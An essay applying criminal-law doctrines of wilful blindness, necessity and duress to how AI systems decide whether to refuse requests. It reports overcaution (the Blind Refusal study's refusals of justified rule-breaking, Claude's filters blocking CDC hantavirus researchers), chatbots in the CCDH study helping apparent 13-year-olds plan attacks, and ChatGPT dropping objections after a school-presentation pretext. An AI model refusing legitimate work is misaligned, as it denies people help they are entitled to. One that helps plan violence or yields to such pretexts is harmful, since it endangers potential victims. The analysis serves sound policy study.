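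The U.S. Supreme Court set out the usual test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil case. A person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness does not meet this test, nor does failing to investigate a remote possibility. In *Global-Tech*, a Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

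OpenAI's rule that its assistant should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse is not wilful blindness when someone asks an ordinary question about a lock, because there is no high probability that the person is a burglar. The rule is harder to defend once a requester has given real grounds for suspicion, although the assistant can then act on what it has already seen without asking anything. A company would come closer to wilful blindness if it had evidence that users disclosed violent plans early in conversations and chose a filter that read only the latest message to avoid having to act on those plans. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate blindness, and they would readily do so in such a case if someone could prove why the company chose the filter.

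### Which standard suits a refusal

A burglar who wants help with a lock might give no reason, hint at one by adding that the house belongs to a neighbour who is away until Sunday, or say that he is going to rob the place tonight. If a developer turned the standards into refusal rules, those rules would call for different responses.

| Standard for refusing | He says nothing | He hints | He announces the plan |
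|---|---|---|---|
| The helper wants the crime to succeed (Model Penal Code) | Help | Help | Help |
| The helper knows of the plan (Parker) | Help | Help | Refuse |
| The helper knows or is wilfully blind to it | Help | Refuse only if the hint makes a crime highly probable | Refuse |
| The helper thinks a crime probable (New York) | Help | Refuse if the hint is strong | Refuse |
| Helping would be unreasonable given the risk (adapted from section 50) | Help, unless the possible harm is extreme | Give less detail, or refuse | Refuse |

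The purpose standard gives the wrong result in the last column. A chatbot has no more stake in the burglary than Lauria had in his customers' work, so under this standard it would keep helping a man who had told it what he was about to do. This doesn't show that the Model Penal Code is mistaken, because its drafters were deciding whom to send to prison. A refusal is far less serious for the requester than prison is for a defendant, so it needs a lower threshold. People commonly refuse to help with things that would not make them accomplices. An ironmonger, for example, doesn't need proof of purpose to refuse to sell a crowbar.

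Invented numbers can illustrate the problem with the middle rows. Suppose again that 10,000 people ask about the lock and ten of them are burglars. Six of the burglars say nothing about their plans, three hint at them and one announces his. Among the innocent people, 27 say something that sounds like a hint, because they are feeding a neighbour's cat or writing a crime novel, and one announces a burglary as a joke.

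| What the requester says | Burglars | Innocent people | Chance that the requester is a burglar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 9,962 | 0.06% |
| A hint | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| An announcement | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Under New York's standard, the system would help everyone who hinted, because a one-in-ten chance does not make a burglary probable. Even the announcement is a borderline case. Helping the people who hint is perhaps tolerable when the question is about a front-door lock. If the question were about a gun and the hint concerned a school, one chance in ten would be alarming, and hardly anyone would want the system to wait to refuse until a massacre was more likely than not.

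A fixed level of probability is therefore a poor rule for refusals, because the level should fall as the possible harm rises. The test of reasonableness in section 50 allows for this by including the seriousness of the expected offence. For a dangerous pathogen, the level may be so low that the helper's position alone justifies a flat refusal, without implying that the particular requester is guilty. The English test also allows a partial answer. For example, the helper could respond to the person who hints by saying that a locksmith will open the door if the owner confirms it. OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful facilitation" works in a similar way.

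Judgements based on hints are also the most likely to be unfair. A novelist's questions can sound more sinister than a competent thief's, and a person who writes in broken English or street slang may sound more sinister than either. Lord Reid's worry about landlords who turned away anyone of exotic appearance also applies here. A developer can reduce the problem by having the system consider only what a requester indicates about a plan, such as a target, a time or a grievance against someone, and ignore tone.

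Refusing the man who announces his plan to commit burglary can still be worthwhile, even though some people in his position will open a new conversation and leave out the plan. Others disclose their plans because they are angry, very young or not considering that the system might refuse, and a refusal at that point inconveniences almost no honest people.

### Help after a warning

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and journalists from CNN tested this last kind of case in November and December 2025. CCDH published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. The researchers set up accounts as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and tried ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, bombings of religious buildings and assassinations. In each conversation, the supposed boy first showed signs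 of distress, then asked about past attacks, and then about possible targets and weapons.

Many of the final questions, such as requests for a map of a school, the address of a politician's office or advice on a hunting rifle, would have been innocent from someone else. The earlier messages made them much more suspicious, but the chatbots often answered. DeepSeek ended its advice on long-range rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", and CCDH found that eight of the ten chatbots regularly helped.

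Across all ten chatbots, about three-quarters of responses gave help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Gizmodo reports that the chatbots helped American accounts in 76% of responses and refused in 20%. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped, and Claude also tried to discourage the user in 76% of its responses.

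OpenAI and Google each answered that it had introduced a new model since the tests. LexisNexis' *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that Google also argued that the current Gemini had given nothing a person could not find in a library or on the open web. That argument works better for a map than for a conversation, because a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions, and a librarian who had heard a boy talk about shooting his classmates would not fetch him the map. The point about new models is fairer, since all of these percentages describe systems that are now about a year old.

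The study has other limits. Gizmodo considered its scope and statistical rigour modest. Eighteen scenarios can show that a failure happens, but not how often it happens to real users, very few of whom are planning a massacre. The headline rates also do not distinguish chatbots that missed the warning signs from those that gave them some weight but answered anyway. Researchers could test this by asking the same models the same final questions without the earlier messages. If the refusal rate barely changed, the models were responding to the wording of the final question.

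Still, the difference between the chatbots is hard to dismiss, because they all received the same sort of conversation. Claude's refusals show that the earlier messages contained enough warning for a chatbot to refuse. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), a notice of a May 2026 meeting, reports that the Centre's staff drew the same conclusion. It also describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT dropped its objections when the supposed child claimed to need the information for a school presentation, so a system can react to a warning and still be easily persuaded to help.

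*XSTest* and similar tests measure how often systems refuse innocent questions that sound dangerous. CCDH found the opposite error, in which systems answered questions that sounded innocent but had become dangerous. Both errors can happen when a system gives too much weight to the words of a request and too little to what the rest of the conversation reveals about its purpose. Simply making a system refuse more often would reduce the second error but increase the first. New York's law on facilitation suggests a more selective change, since it expects more caution from an adult who helps a child, and CCDH's test accounts gave their age as 13.

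### The developer's state of mind

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin propose applying objective standards to the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI, instead of looking for a guilty mind. They point out that programs do not have intentions as people do, so rules that depend on intention might leave no one liable for the harm programs cause. Under their approach, a court could presume that a company intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability.

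Ayres and Balkin's main argument is about the purpose of mens rea. In defamation law, for example, a public figure must prove that a journalist knew a story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because people would otherwise be afraid to discuss public affairs. A program cannot be afraid and has no freedom of speech to lose. They therefore compare a false statement by a chatbot to a defective product. For copyright, they propose a safe harbour for companies that take a set of reasonable precautions, even though some infringing output will get through.

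This is persuasive as far as the program goes, but a developer can be afraid of liability, and much of the harm from its caution falls on users. In *Ruan*, Breyer worried that frightened doctors would undertreat their patients. Similarly, a developer facing liability for every burglary would withhold useful answers from locksmiths. A duty of reasonable care reduces this danger because a court can consider how useful the answer was to everyone else. Ayres and Balkin leave open both this standard and strict liability, which does not reduce the danger.

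The law can probably also deal with harm done by a machine that has no mind, just as it deals with harm done by a dog without considering what the dog intended. In *People v. Knoller*, a Californian woman kept two large dogs that had frightened or attacked people and other animals about 30 times. She took them unmuzzled through her apartment building, where they killed a neighbour. Just Security's account of the case describes repeated warnings that she had ignored. A jury convicted her of murder among other charges, and the state's highest court held that the murder charge required proof that she knew she was endangering someone's life. An owner's knowledge can therefore support a conviction for what a mindless agent does. This approach fails when the owner had no warning, but in that case it isn't obvious that anyone deserves to be convicted.

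Prosecutors have found such knowledge difficult to prove against manufacturers. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Ford Pinto, arguing that its executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous. The jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged the distracted backup driver instead.

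Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in Tallahassee, where a gunman killed two people in April 2025. According to Sheppard, the gunman asked ChatGPT on the day of the attack when the student union was busiest, how to handle his gun and how the country would likely react to a shooting on that campus. Ramsden and Loring (2026) explain in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* that the investigation relies on a statute under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier's office demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of violence, and its policies on reporting possible crimes to the police, from March 2024 to April 2026.

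Sheppard thinks that a person who had given ChatGPT's answers would clearly be an accomplice to murder. This is less clear than she suggests, because by her own account of *Lauria* the helper must want the crime to succeed, and answering questions does not prove that. But a person who understood what the gunman was planning and told him the busiest hour would have a very weak defense before a jury, and under *Lauria* knowledge alone may be enough for grave crimes.

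OpenAI is in a stronger position than that imaginary person. Florida's standard jury instruction requires a helper to have had a conscious intent that the crime be done, and nothing made public so far suggests that anybody at OpenAI wanted a shooting or was reading the conversation. Ramsden and Loring think the state is instead looking for records showing that employees knew about a serious risk and that the company made its design choices regardless. They compare this to the evidence that led a New Mexico jury to find Meta liable for harm to children. But that was a civil case, and such evidence would support a charge of recklessness better than one of aiding a murder.

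Sheppard accepts that current law probably cannot hold the company criminally liable, and proposes that prosecutors be allowed to use a functional equivalent of mens rea. If a chatbot has full information about a highly foreseeable crime and produces answers that plainly assist it, the law would treat the chatbot as if it had a guilty mind. She leaves open whom a court would then punish. The test is useful for deciding when a system should refuse, because it depends on what was in the conversation. But it has the defect that troubled Breyer when used as a ground for punishing people, since an engineer could be convicted based on a state of mind that no one had.

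Since the criminal inquiry began, Uthmeier has also sued OpenAI in civil court, on 1 June 2026, and on 28 September he asked for a temporary injunction that would restrict the company and block further development of ChatGPT (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). At that point the criminal case was still an investigation of possible charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

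Earlier in September Uthmeier had also said he would push for new criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, as WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports. The effect of such a law would depend largely on the state of mind it required. If prosecutors had to prove that a company knew its product was helping people plan murders and did nothing, the law would resemble New York's facilitation offence. If they had to prove only that the product had helped, the law would impose strict liability on developers, who could protect themselves most easily by refusing anyone whose question mentioned a gun, a school or a lock.

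## Necessity and justified rule-breaking

The father outside the smoking house intends to break his neighbour's lock, just as a vandal would, so intent alone gives a court no reason to treat them differently. The father's defence is necessity, which justifies conduct that would otherwise be an offence when it avoids a greater harm.

Necessity always involves a choice, as with the father, who could have stayed on the pavement. For that reason, the law review article *The Necessity Defense* distinguishes necessity from cases without a voluntary act, such as the sleepwalker's.

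### The choice of evils

Section 3.02 of the *Model Penal Code* calls the defence a "choice of evils" and sets four conditions:

1. The person believes that the conduct is necessary to avoid a harm to themselves or someone else.
2. That harm is greater than the one the law they are breaking exists to prevent.
3. Neither the Code nor the law defining the offence already has an exception or defence for the specific situation.
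4. No legislative purpose to exclude the justification plainly appears.

The first condition depends on what the person believed, so an honest mistake can satisfy it. For the second, the judge or jury decides which harm is the lesser, as the textbook section *§ 22.05. Model Penal Code* explains, so the person's own ranking of the harms doesn't matter. A driver who swerves into a cyclist to protect his car's paintwork has no defence, even if he sincerely believes that a scratch is worse than the cyclist's injury.

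Someone who negligently caused or misjudged the emergency loses the necessity defence only for offences that require no more than negligence, and someone who did so recklessly loses it only for offences that require no more than recklessness. Once there is some evidence of necessity, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Even after an acquittal, the neighbour may still be able to sue for the price of the lock.

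The common-law version is narrower and usually requires that the harm be imminent and that the person have no lawful way to avoid it. The Code has no separate rule about imminence, and a lawful alternative matters only because it makes the offence unnecessary. Hawaii adopted the Code's wording almost unchanged but added the word "imminent", as the Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* shows. Delaware's statute, reprinted in PocketLaw's *Justification — Choice of evils*, is stricter still. It covers only an emergency measure against an injury that is about to occur through no fault of the defendant, and that injury must clearly outweigh the one the broken law is meant to prevent.

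Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* reports that the federal government and most American states have never enacted a general necessity defence, and that the Model Penal Code's version is "bad law almost everywhere". Courts can still recognise necessity without a statute, but a defendant can't count on them to do so.

### Dudley and Stephens

In July 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank and left four of its crew adrift in an open boat. After about 20 days the captain, Thomas Dudley, and Edwin Stephens killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was too weak to resist. The third man, Brooks, had objected to the killing, according to the Oxford ethics blog Practical Ethics (2009), but he ate the body with the others. A ship rescued them four days later.

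The jury at Exeter found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and that Parker would probably have died before them. It left the judges to decide whether killing him was murder. Five judges of the Queen's Bench Division held that it was, and Lord Coleridge gave their reasons in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*.

Some of these reasons came from Lord Hale, a leading authority on English criminal law. He had allowed a private person to kill out of necessity only in self-defence, and Parker had threatened nobody. Hale had not even accepted hunger as a defence to stealing food. Coleridge declined to follow Francis Bacon, who had disagreed with Hale on both points and had written that a shipwrecked man could lawfully push another off a plank to save himself.

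Coleridge also doubted that the killing had been necessary. A ship might have picked the men up the next day, or never, and in either case the boy's death would have achieved nothing. This argument is weak because the ship actually came on the fourth day, and the jury found that the men would probably have died by then without the food.

His better argument was that the defence would leave the decision to the man who stood to gain from it. "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" he asked. He also could not see how anyone would compare the value of lives. Dudley and Stephens had chosen the weakest person in the boat, although it was no more necessary to kill him than one of the grown men. Coleridge feared that other killers would use the same plea to excuse ordinary crimes. If the law was too severe on these two, the Crown could show mercy. LegalFly's *R v. Dudley and Stephens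 (1884)* records that the Crown commuted their death sentences to six months' imprisonment.

Practical Ethics sets out the case for the sailors. Dudley said that all four would have died if they hadn't killed Parker, and Parker was the closest to death and the only one without a family. Section 3.02 has no exception for homicide, so under the Code the defendants could at least have argued that one death was a lesser evil than four. Coleridge's objection to how they chose whom to kill would still apply.

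The decision in R v Dudley and Stephens is narrower than its reputation suggests. Lord Coleridge quoted, without disagreeing, a commission on the criminal law that had refused to say either that necessity always justifies a crime or that it never does. The court held that necessity does not justify killing an innocent person to save oneself, but it did not forbid a father to break a lock to rescue his daughter from a fire.

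### Why the defence matters to a helper

On the usual view, if an act is right, helping with it is right too. The Model Penal Code reaches this result in two ways. An accomplice is someone who aids an offence, and a father whose entry is justified has committed none, so a passer-by who lends him a crowbar has no offence to be an accomplice to. She also has a defence of her own, because section 3.02 covers harm to "another" as well as to oneself. The Code's rules on force work similarly. A person may use force to protect a stranger who, as far as she can tell, would be entitled to use it himself. (Excuses work differently, since a person with an excuse has still done wrong.)

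The passer-by's defence depends on her own belief. If a burglar tricks her with a story about a toddler, she is justified in lending the crowbar, except for any offence that requires only carelessness. If she knows that the child is safe at a friend's house, she isn't justified, even if the father sincerely believes the child is in danger, and she should tell him where the child is.

An AI system can't be convicted, so it doesn't need the necessity defence, but the reasoning behind that defence still bears on what the system should do. Most false refusals only deprive people of something they wanted, but refusing to help someone whose act is justified by necessity allows what the criminal law itself considers the greater harm.

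### The father's case, element by element

The father clearly meets most of the conditions. He believes his daughter is in danger. Smoke can kill within minutes, so the harm is imminent enough for Hawaii and Delaware as well as for the Code. A child's life outweighs a lock and a neighbour's privacy. Nothing suggests that any legislature meant its laws against trespass and property damage to prevent someone from rescuing a toddler from a burning house.

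The condition about existing defences could matter in court but would hardly matter to a helper. If the state has a special rule for emergency entry, the father has to rely on that rule rather than choice of evils. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-302* notes a case in which a defendant could not have the jury consider choice of evils because the law of self-defence already covered his situation.

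The hardest question is whether he has an alternative, and the answer affects what a helper should tell him. If a fire engine is turning into the street, or the woman opposite has a key, he doesn't need to touch the lock. If he has to get in by himself, a beginner can break a window much faster than he can pick a lock. The emergency may justify breaking in even if picking the lock isn't a sensible way to do it. A good reply would tell him to ring the fire service at once, and would mention the window before the lock. The fire service may tell him not to go in at all.

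Suppose the toddler wandered off because her father was looking at his phone. Under the Code, he would lose the defence only for offences that require only carelessness. In Delaware, where the emergency must arise through no fault of the defendant, he might lose it altogether. A helper has good reason to disregard this part of the test, because the father's carelessness doesn't make the child less worth saving.

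### Requests to break a rule

*XSTest* and similar tests measure refusals of harmless requests, so they can't show how AI systems treat someone who has a good reason to break a rule. Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali and Seth Lazar designed *Blind Refusal*, published in April 2026, to find out. They call a rule "defeated" when there is good reason not to comply with it, and they divided their cases into five families:

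- In the control cases, the rule is sound and fairly applied, and the user has no special reason to break it.
- The authority may be illegitimate. A flight attendant, for instance, invents a ban on cabin photographs and orders a passenger to delete some.
- The rule's content may be indefensible, as when a town makes residents sort their recycling into five categories and then sends it all to the same landfill.
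- The application may be unfair. A street vendor gets a fine for trading without a permit while dozens of others on the block trade undisturbed.
- The rule may be sound but the exception justified, as when a hiker crosses private farmland because a flood has washed out the only public trail back to his car.

The researchers combined these families with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and sports clubs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the 1,290 cases as informal messages of 50 to 200 words. Each user had to ask for help doing the forbidden thing, because in earlier versions too many had asked for help with a complaint or finding a lawyer.

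Automated checks then screened the cases. One rejected any case that was implausible, left out facts a reader would need, or involved a method, such as forgery, that would give a model a separate reason to refuse. Another rejected cases in which a politically moderate, impartial person would not immediately see that the rule was unjust or the exception warranted. A third flagged, but did not remove, cases where a helpful answer would require knowledge that is dangerous in itself. Two human reviewers each passed 98% of a sample of 200 finished cases.

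Eighteen model configurations from seven families received the cases without operator instructions. GPT-5.4 graded the replies without being told which model had written them. A reply counted as help only if the user could act on it to get round the rule. All other replies counted as refusals, including sympathetic ones that suggested lawful alternatives. Two people checked 200 of these classifications and agreed with nearly all.

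| Cases | Replies that helped |
|---|---|
| Sound rules (control) | 4.2% |
| All defeated rules | 24.6% |
| Illegitimate authority | 32.9% |
| Justified exceptions | 22.7% |

Models distinguished defeated rules from sound ones to some extent, but they still refused about three-quarters of requests to get around a defeated rule. Models helped least with justified exceptions, the family of the four that is closest to necessity. Dangerous content explains only part of these refusals, since models still refused 59.6% of the time where the third check had found no dual-use concern.

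Models differed widely. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of defeated-rule cases, and letting the model reason before answering did not improve the results. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but also with 33.5% of the control cases. The researchers conclude that Grok 4 was more permissive than the others and no more discriminating, but the second point depends on the measure. Grok 4's two rates differ by 24.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average gap of about 20 and more than twice the largest gap possible for any GPT-5.4 configuration. But Grok 4 was only 1.7 times as likely to help with a defeated rule as with a sound one, while the models as a group were almost six times as likely. This ratio is the better measure for someone who worries mainly about helping people evade good rules. The researchers rated Claude and Gemini best overall, though neither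 helped often with defeated rules while helping very little with sound ones.

Models often discussed the reason for breaking the rule and then declined anyway. They discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5% of defeated-rule cases, and 56.5% of the refusals in those cases included such a discussion. The true figures are probably lower, because the human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 gave models credit for this too readily. But even much lower figures would mean that some models wrote out the relevant reason and did not act on it, a problem that better reading of the request would not fix.

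### How much of this is about necessity

Much of the justified-exception family would not qualify as necessity in a court. Two of its 13 kinds of case, urgency and the lack of any lawful alternative, resemble the common-law requirements, and some others involve breaking a rule to benefit someone else. The rest include conscientious objection, civil disobedience and crossing an empty street at two in the morning. Jaywalking at that hour doesn't avoid a greater evil, so a court would be more likely to apply section 2.12 of the Model Penal Code, which requires judges to dismiss charges over trivial violations.

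A few of the definitions use examples of conduct that is not clearly justified. One describes a driver who speeds through a school zone because he is late for work, and another describes a company that hides serious risks in dense footnotes. The check for obvious injustice may have removed cases like these. If some got through, the models were right to refuse them, and the 22.7% makes the models look worse than they were.

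If a model told the father only to ring the fire service, the study's grader would count that as a refusal. But under the common-law test, a person who has a lawful alternative has no necessity defence, so pointing one out can be the right answer. GPT-5.4 also labelled about 70% of the unhelpful replies as mentioning a harm separate from the broken rule, such as physical danger from bypassing a safety device. The researchers and the human reviewers both thought GPT-5.4 applied this label too often, but some of the models were probably still weighing consequences and not just defending rules.

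Every case is also invented, and the user's story is written to be true. The first automated check required that a reader could tell from the message alone whether the reason was good. A real tenant may leave out the letter that explains the rule, and a real burglar will lie if it helps. The study therefore tests what a model does once it has the facts, not how readily it should believe what a user says. It covers only obvious cases, not disputed ones. Newer models have replaced many of those tested, so the percentages are a better guide to how the problem arises than to how common it is now.

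### The hantavirus outbreak

A real emergency would be better evidence, and there may have been one in 2026. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The article doesn't say which version of Claude was involved, what the researchers asked or how long the block lasted.

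The outbreak was probably the one on the cruise ship *MV Hondius*, which epidemiologists boarded in Praia in early May, on its way to Tenerife (Stobbe, 2026, *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*). That month, a forum user called pell described something similar in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no answer when asked how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. Instead, pell got a notice that safety filters had paused the chat, with an offer to use an older model. This makes the report about the CDC more plausible, but an anonymous user's experience can't confirm it.

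If the report is accurate, the researchers were not breaking any law, so they did not need a legal defence. They were blocked by Anthropic's own rule. The choice-of-evils test can still help to judge whether Anthropic should have made an exception. An outbreak is an imminent harm, and a government laboratory that studies a virus is trying to reduce that harm. But the researchers also had colleagues, published papers and perhaps other AI systems, so how much harm the block did depends on how quickly they could get what they needed elsewhere.

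An automatic exception for anyone who mentions an outbreak would be a poor remedy, because someone who wants to spread a virus could mention it too. When Anthropic later narrowed its biology safeguards, the change mostly helped people with everyday medical questions. Permission arranged before the next outbreak would help researchers like these more.

### Should a helper judge necessity at all?

Coleridge's question about who is to judge necessity applies to a helper as well as to a man in a lifeboat. A burglar can easily claim that a toddler is locked in a house filling with smoke, and use the supposed emergency as an excuse for not answering questions. Burglars would soon learn to make this claim if an AI system reliably explained locks to anyone who did.

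Courts are in a much better position than an AI system to judge necessity, because they consider it after the event, with a report from the fire service and witnesses whom lawyers can cross-examine. The Code can let people act on their own beliefs partly because a court may examine those beliefs later. Few of the thousands of occasions on which an AI system believes a story will lead to a trial, so hardly anyone will examine them.

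The third and fourth conditions of the Code's test raise a further difficulty. Suppose a legislature bans a drug except in approved trials. It presumably considered patients who are too ill to wait, so a court would have good reason to reject a necessity defence from a patient who bought the drug anyway. An AI system that helped such patients find a supplier would be overriding the legislature's decision. Hoffheimer's findings strengthen this objection, since many legislatures have declined to give even juries a general power to make exceptions. A company that trains such an exception into a system with millions of users is acting more like a legislature than a jury.

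These are good reasons for caution, but a system that refuses is still making a judgment, because it has decided that the rule should stand. Someone has to decide before the evidence is available, since a court that can acquit the father next year can't get his daughter out of the house tonight. Coleridge objected to leaving the decision with the person who benefits from it. On that point, an AI system is a better judge than the father because it gains nothing from the entry, though it isn't perfectly neutral, since its developer may gain from pleasing users or avoiding blame. A court can still examine the father's story afterwards, and if he was lying, the conversation may be evidence against him.

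The objection about legislatures is strong where lawmakers have dealt with the situation, as with the banned drug, but weak for most emergencies, which no statute mentions. A system can respect lawmakers' decisions about specific situations without assuming that every prohibition accounts for emergencies such as a child in a fire.

*Dudley and Stephens* also suggests how a developer might combine a fixed limit with judgement. The court held that no emergency justifies killing an innocent person to survive, but it left open whether necessity could excuse lesser offences. Similarly, a developer could have its system refuse instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen whatever emergency the requester describes, but consider a claimed emergency when someone asks how to open a locked front door, because believing a liar would do far less harm there.

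Such a limit would sometimes stop people with excellent reasons, including vaccine scientists whose work may save many lives. But a vaccine usually takes years to develop, which leaves time to check who the scientists are.

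## Duress and competence: what an excuse means for someone asked to help

The fourth of the five requesters wants the neighbour's door open because a man has threatened to maim her brother. Suppose she explains this to an AI system and the system believes her. A court that believed her would probably acquit her, as it would acquit the father. But an acquittal based on an excuse doesn't support the conclusion that the system should help them both.

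In *A Plea for Excuses*, the philosopher J. L. Austin (1961) found that ordinary speech makes the same distinction between justifying an act and excusing the person who did it. Austin thought the average excuse gets us only "out of the fire into the frying pan". He also noticed that whether an excuse is acceptable depends on the harm. A man can say that he trod on a snail inadvertently, but if he trod on a baby, people will reply that he should have looked where he was going.

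If the woman empties the safe, the neighbour loses what was in it and the man gets what he wanted. Her fear is a reason not to blame her, but it doesn't excuse a stranger whom nobody has threatened.

### Why an excuse covers only one person

In the encyclopedia article *Excuse*, Fletcher calls justifications universal, because other people may act on them too. Excuses are personal and cover only someone whose circumstances overwhelmed their freedom of choice. German law extends the excuse to people who act to save a relative or someone else close to them, but a person who intervenes for a stranger has chosen freely.

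An English court applied the same idea in *R v Bourne* (1952) to a man who had terrorised his wife into committing a sexual offence. It upheld his conviction for aiding the offence even though his wife, who was not charged, would have had the defence of duress.

Bourne had made the threats himself, so few people would want to excuse him. Husak (1989), in *Justifications and the Criminal Liability of Accessories*, describes a more sympathetic helper. Someone threatens to bloody a child's nose unless the child's parent burgles a house. The parent confides in a friend, who offers to lend a ladder. On the standard view, which Husak criticises, the parent has the defence of duress but the friend has none, because he acted from sympathy and helped with something wrong.

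Fletcher also draws a distinction between justifications and excuses that bears directly on refusal policies. Justifications are exceptions to rules that the law addresses to the public, so people may rely on them when deciding what to do. Excuses come from norms addressed to judges and juries, who assess what someone has already done. If a person breaks the law because he expects to be excused, that is a good argument against excusing him, since planning on an excuse suggests he was not overwhelmed.

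A refusal policy is set before requests arrive, and anyone can learn it by testing the system. If a system always explained locks to people under threat, it would turn an excuse into a permission, which the person making the threats could exploit by telling his victims what to type.

### When the label is uncertain

The woman might not need an excuse, because the maiming of her brother would be a greater evil than the theft from the safe. She could argue that she chose the lesser evil, and the Model Penal Code's section on duress expressly preserves that defence. Fletcher reports that some scholars classify duress as a justification for this reason, though the more common view is that it is an excuse. If the minority view is right about her, her act was justified, and the standard view is that a stranger may help with a justified act.

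Kent Greenawalt, an American law professor, argued in a 1984 article that the border between justification and excuse is too unclear for the criminal law to separate them systematically. Husak discusses one of his hard cases about unavoidable mistakes, in which a medieval doctor follows the best medical knowledge of his time and so fails to give a patient what we now know to be a cure. Fletcher and Paul Robinson hold that even a reasonable mistake can only excuse, but Greenawalt thinks the doctor was plainly justified. Husak leans towards Greenawalt's view because a rule of conduct has to guide people by what they can know when they act.

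Husak also denies that calling an act justified or excused settles whether others may help, even when everyone agrees on the label. In his view, a justified act is one the law permits, not necessarily one it admires. He imagines a mother who diverts a runaway tram away from her baby and towards a stranger. The law might permit this because it should not demand that she sacrifice her child, but a passer-by with no tie to either victim has no such reason to pull the lever for her. On Husak's view, the friend may lend the ladder if the friendship is close enough to justify taking sides. The essay *Unjustified* goes further and argues that the distinction between justification and excuse cannot usefully settle how to classify defences or difficult cases.

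These objections are good reasons not to build a refusal policy around the labels. A helper can instead consider whether the help would prevent a greater harm than it caused, and whether anything less harmful would work. Under Husak's argument, an AI system also has less freedom than the friend. The friend may be entitled to put the parent's child before the owner of the house, but a system that serves both the woman and her neighbour has no special tie to either.

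### Duress and its limits

Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code excuses a person who commits a crime because someone used or threatened unlawful force against them or anyone else. The defence applies only if a person of reasonable firmness in the same situation would have been unable to resist. A threat to burn a car or reveal a secret does not qualify, because the force must be against a person. Someone who recklessly got into a situation where such threats were likely, perhaps by joining a violent gang, loses the defence.

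English law, unlike the Code, excludes murder from the defence of duress. In 1975 the House of Lords allowed the defence to a man who had driven killers to the scene of a murder. Fletcher quotes Lord Morris, one of the judges, who thought that a law which ignored the plight of such a person would be "censorious and inhumane". The House of Lords overruled that decision in *R v Howe* (1987), holding that duress is no defence to murder, whether the defendant killed or only helped. Michael Howe had taken part in two killings and said he had acted out of fear of an older man. Lord Hailsham thought the law could expect an ordinary person to sacrifice his own life rather than take an innocent one.

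Lord Morris and Lord Hailsham disagreed about whether to punish a man who acted under duress. On either view, a passer-by who understood what Howe was doing and had not been threatened should not have helped him.

### The woman at the gun show

In January 2003 Keshia Dixon bought several guns at two gun shows. She was under indictment for a felony, so receiving them was a crime. She gave a wrong address and falsely stated that she was the actual buyer and was not under indictment. At her trial she admitted knowing that she was breaking the law, but said she had acted out of fear because her boyfriend wanted the guns and had threatened her life and her daughters' safety. The jury convicted her. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by seven votes to two in *Dixon v. United States* (2006), where the dispute was mainly about who had to prove duress.

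Dixon argued that she lacked the required mens rea because she had not chosen freely. Justice John Paul Stevens answered that even if the threats had overcome her will, she still knew that her statements were false and that she was breaking the law. Duress can excuse a person who had a guilty state of mind, but it does not usually show that the person lacked it.

The trial judge had told the jury that the defence had four elements:

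1. Dixon was under an unlawful and imminent threat that gave her good reason to fear death or serious injury.
2. She had not recklessly or negligently put herself in a situation where someone would probably force her to commit the crime.
3. She had no reasonable, legal way both to refuse and to avoid the harm.
4. She could reasonably expect that committing the crime would directly avoid the harm.

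A seller who knew everything Dixon later told the jury would have broken federal law, which forbids selling a gun to someone the seller knows is under indictment, and her fear would not have given him a defence. The better reason to refuse is that the guns were for a man who threatened to hurt Dixon's daughters. The sale might have protected them that afternoon, but it would have armed the man threatening them.

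But just turning her away would have been a poor response, because she would have had to go back to her boyfriend without the guns. A decent seller would have found a way to talk to her out of the boyfriend's sight. The seller could have offered her a phone or gone for the police himself, and given her a harmless explanation for her boyfriend, such as that the paperwork had delayed the sale. By helping her reach the police safely, he might also have given her the legal alternative that the third element concerns.

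### What the threatened burglar should get

An AI system that believes the woman is being threatened should treat the threat as the emergency. It should urge her to call the police if she can safely, and explain how to do it if the man might hear her. In Britain, a person who rings 999 from a mobile phone and cannot speak can press 55 when prompted, which shows that the call is real. The system could also suggest that she warn her brother, keep the man's messages as evidence and consider whether he can read her phone.

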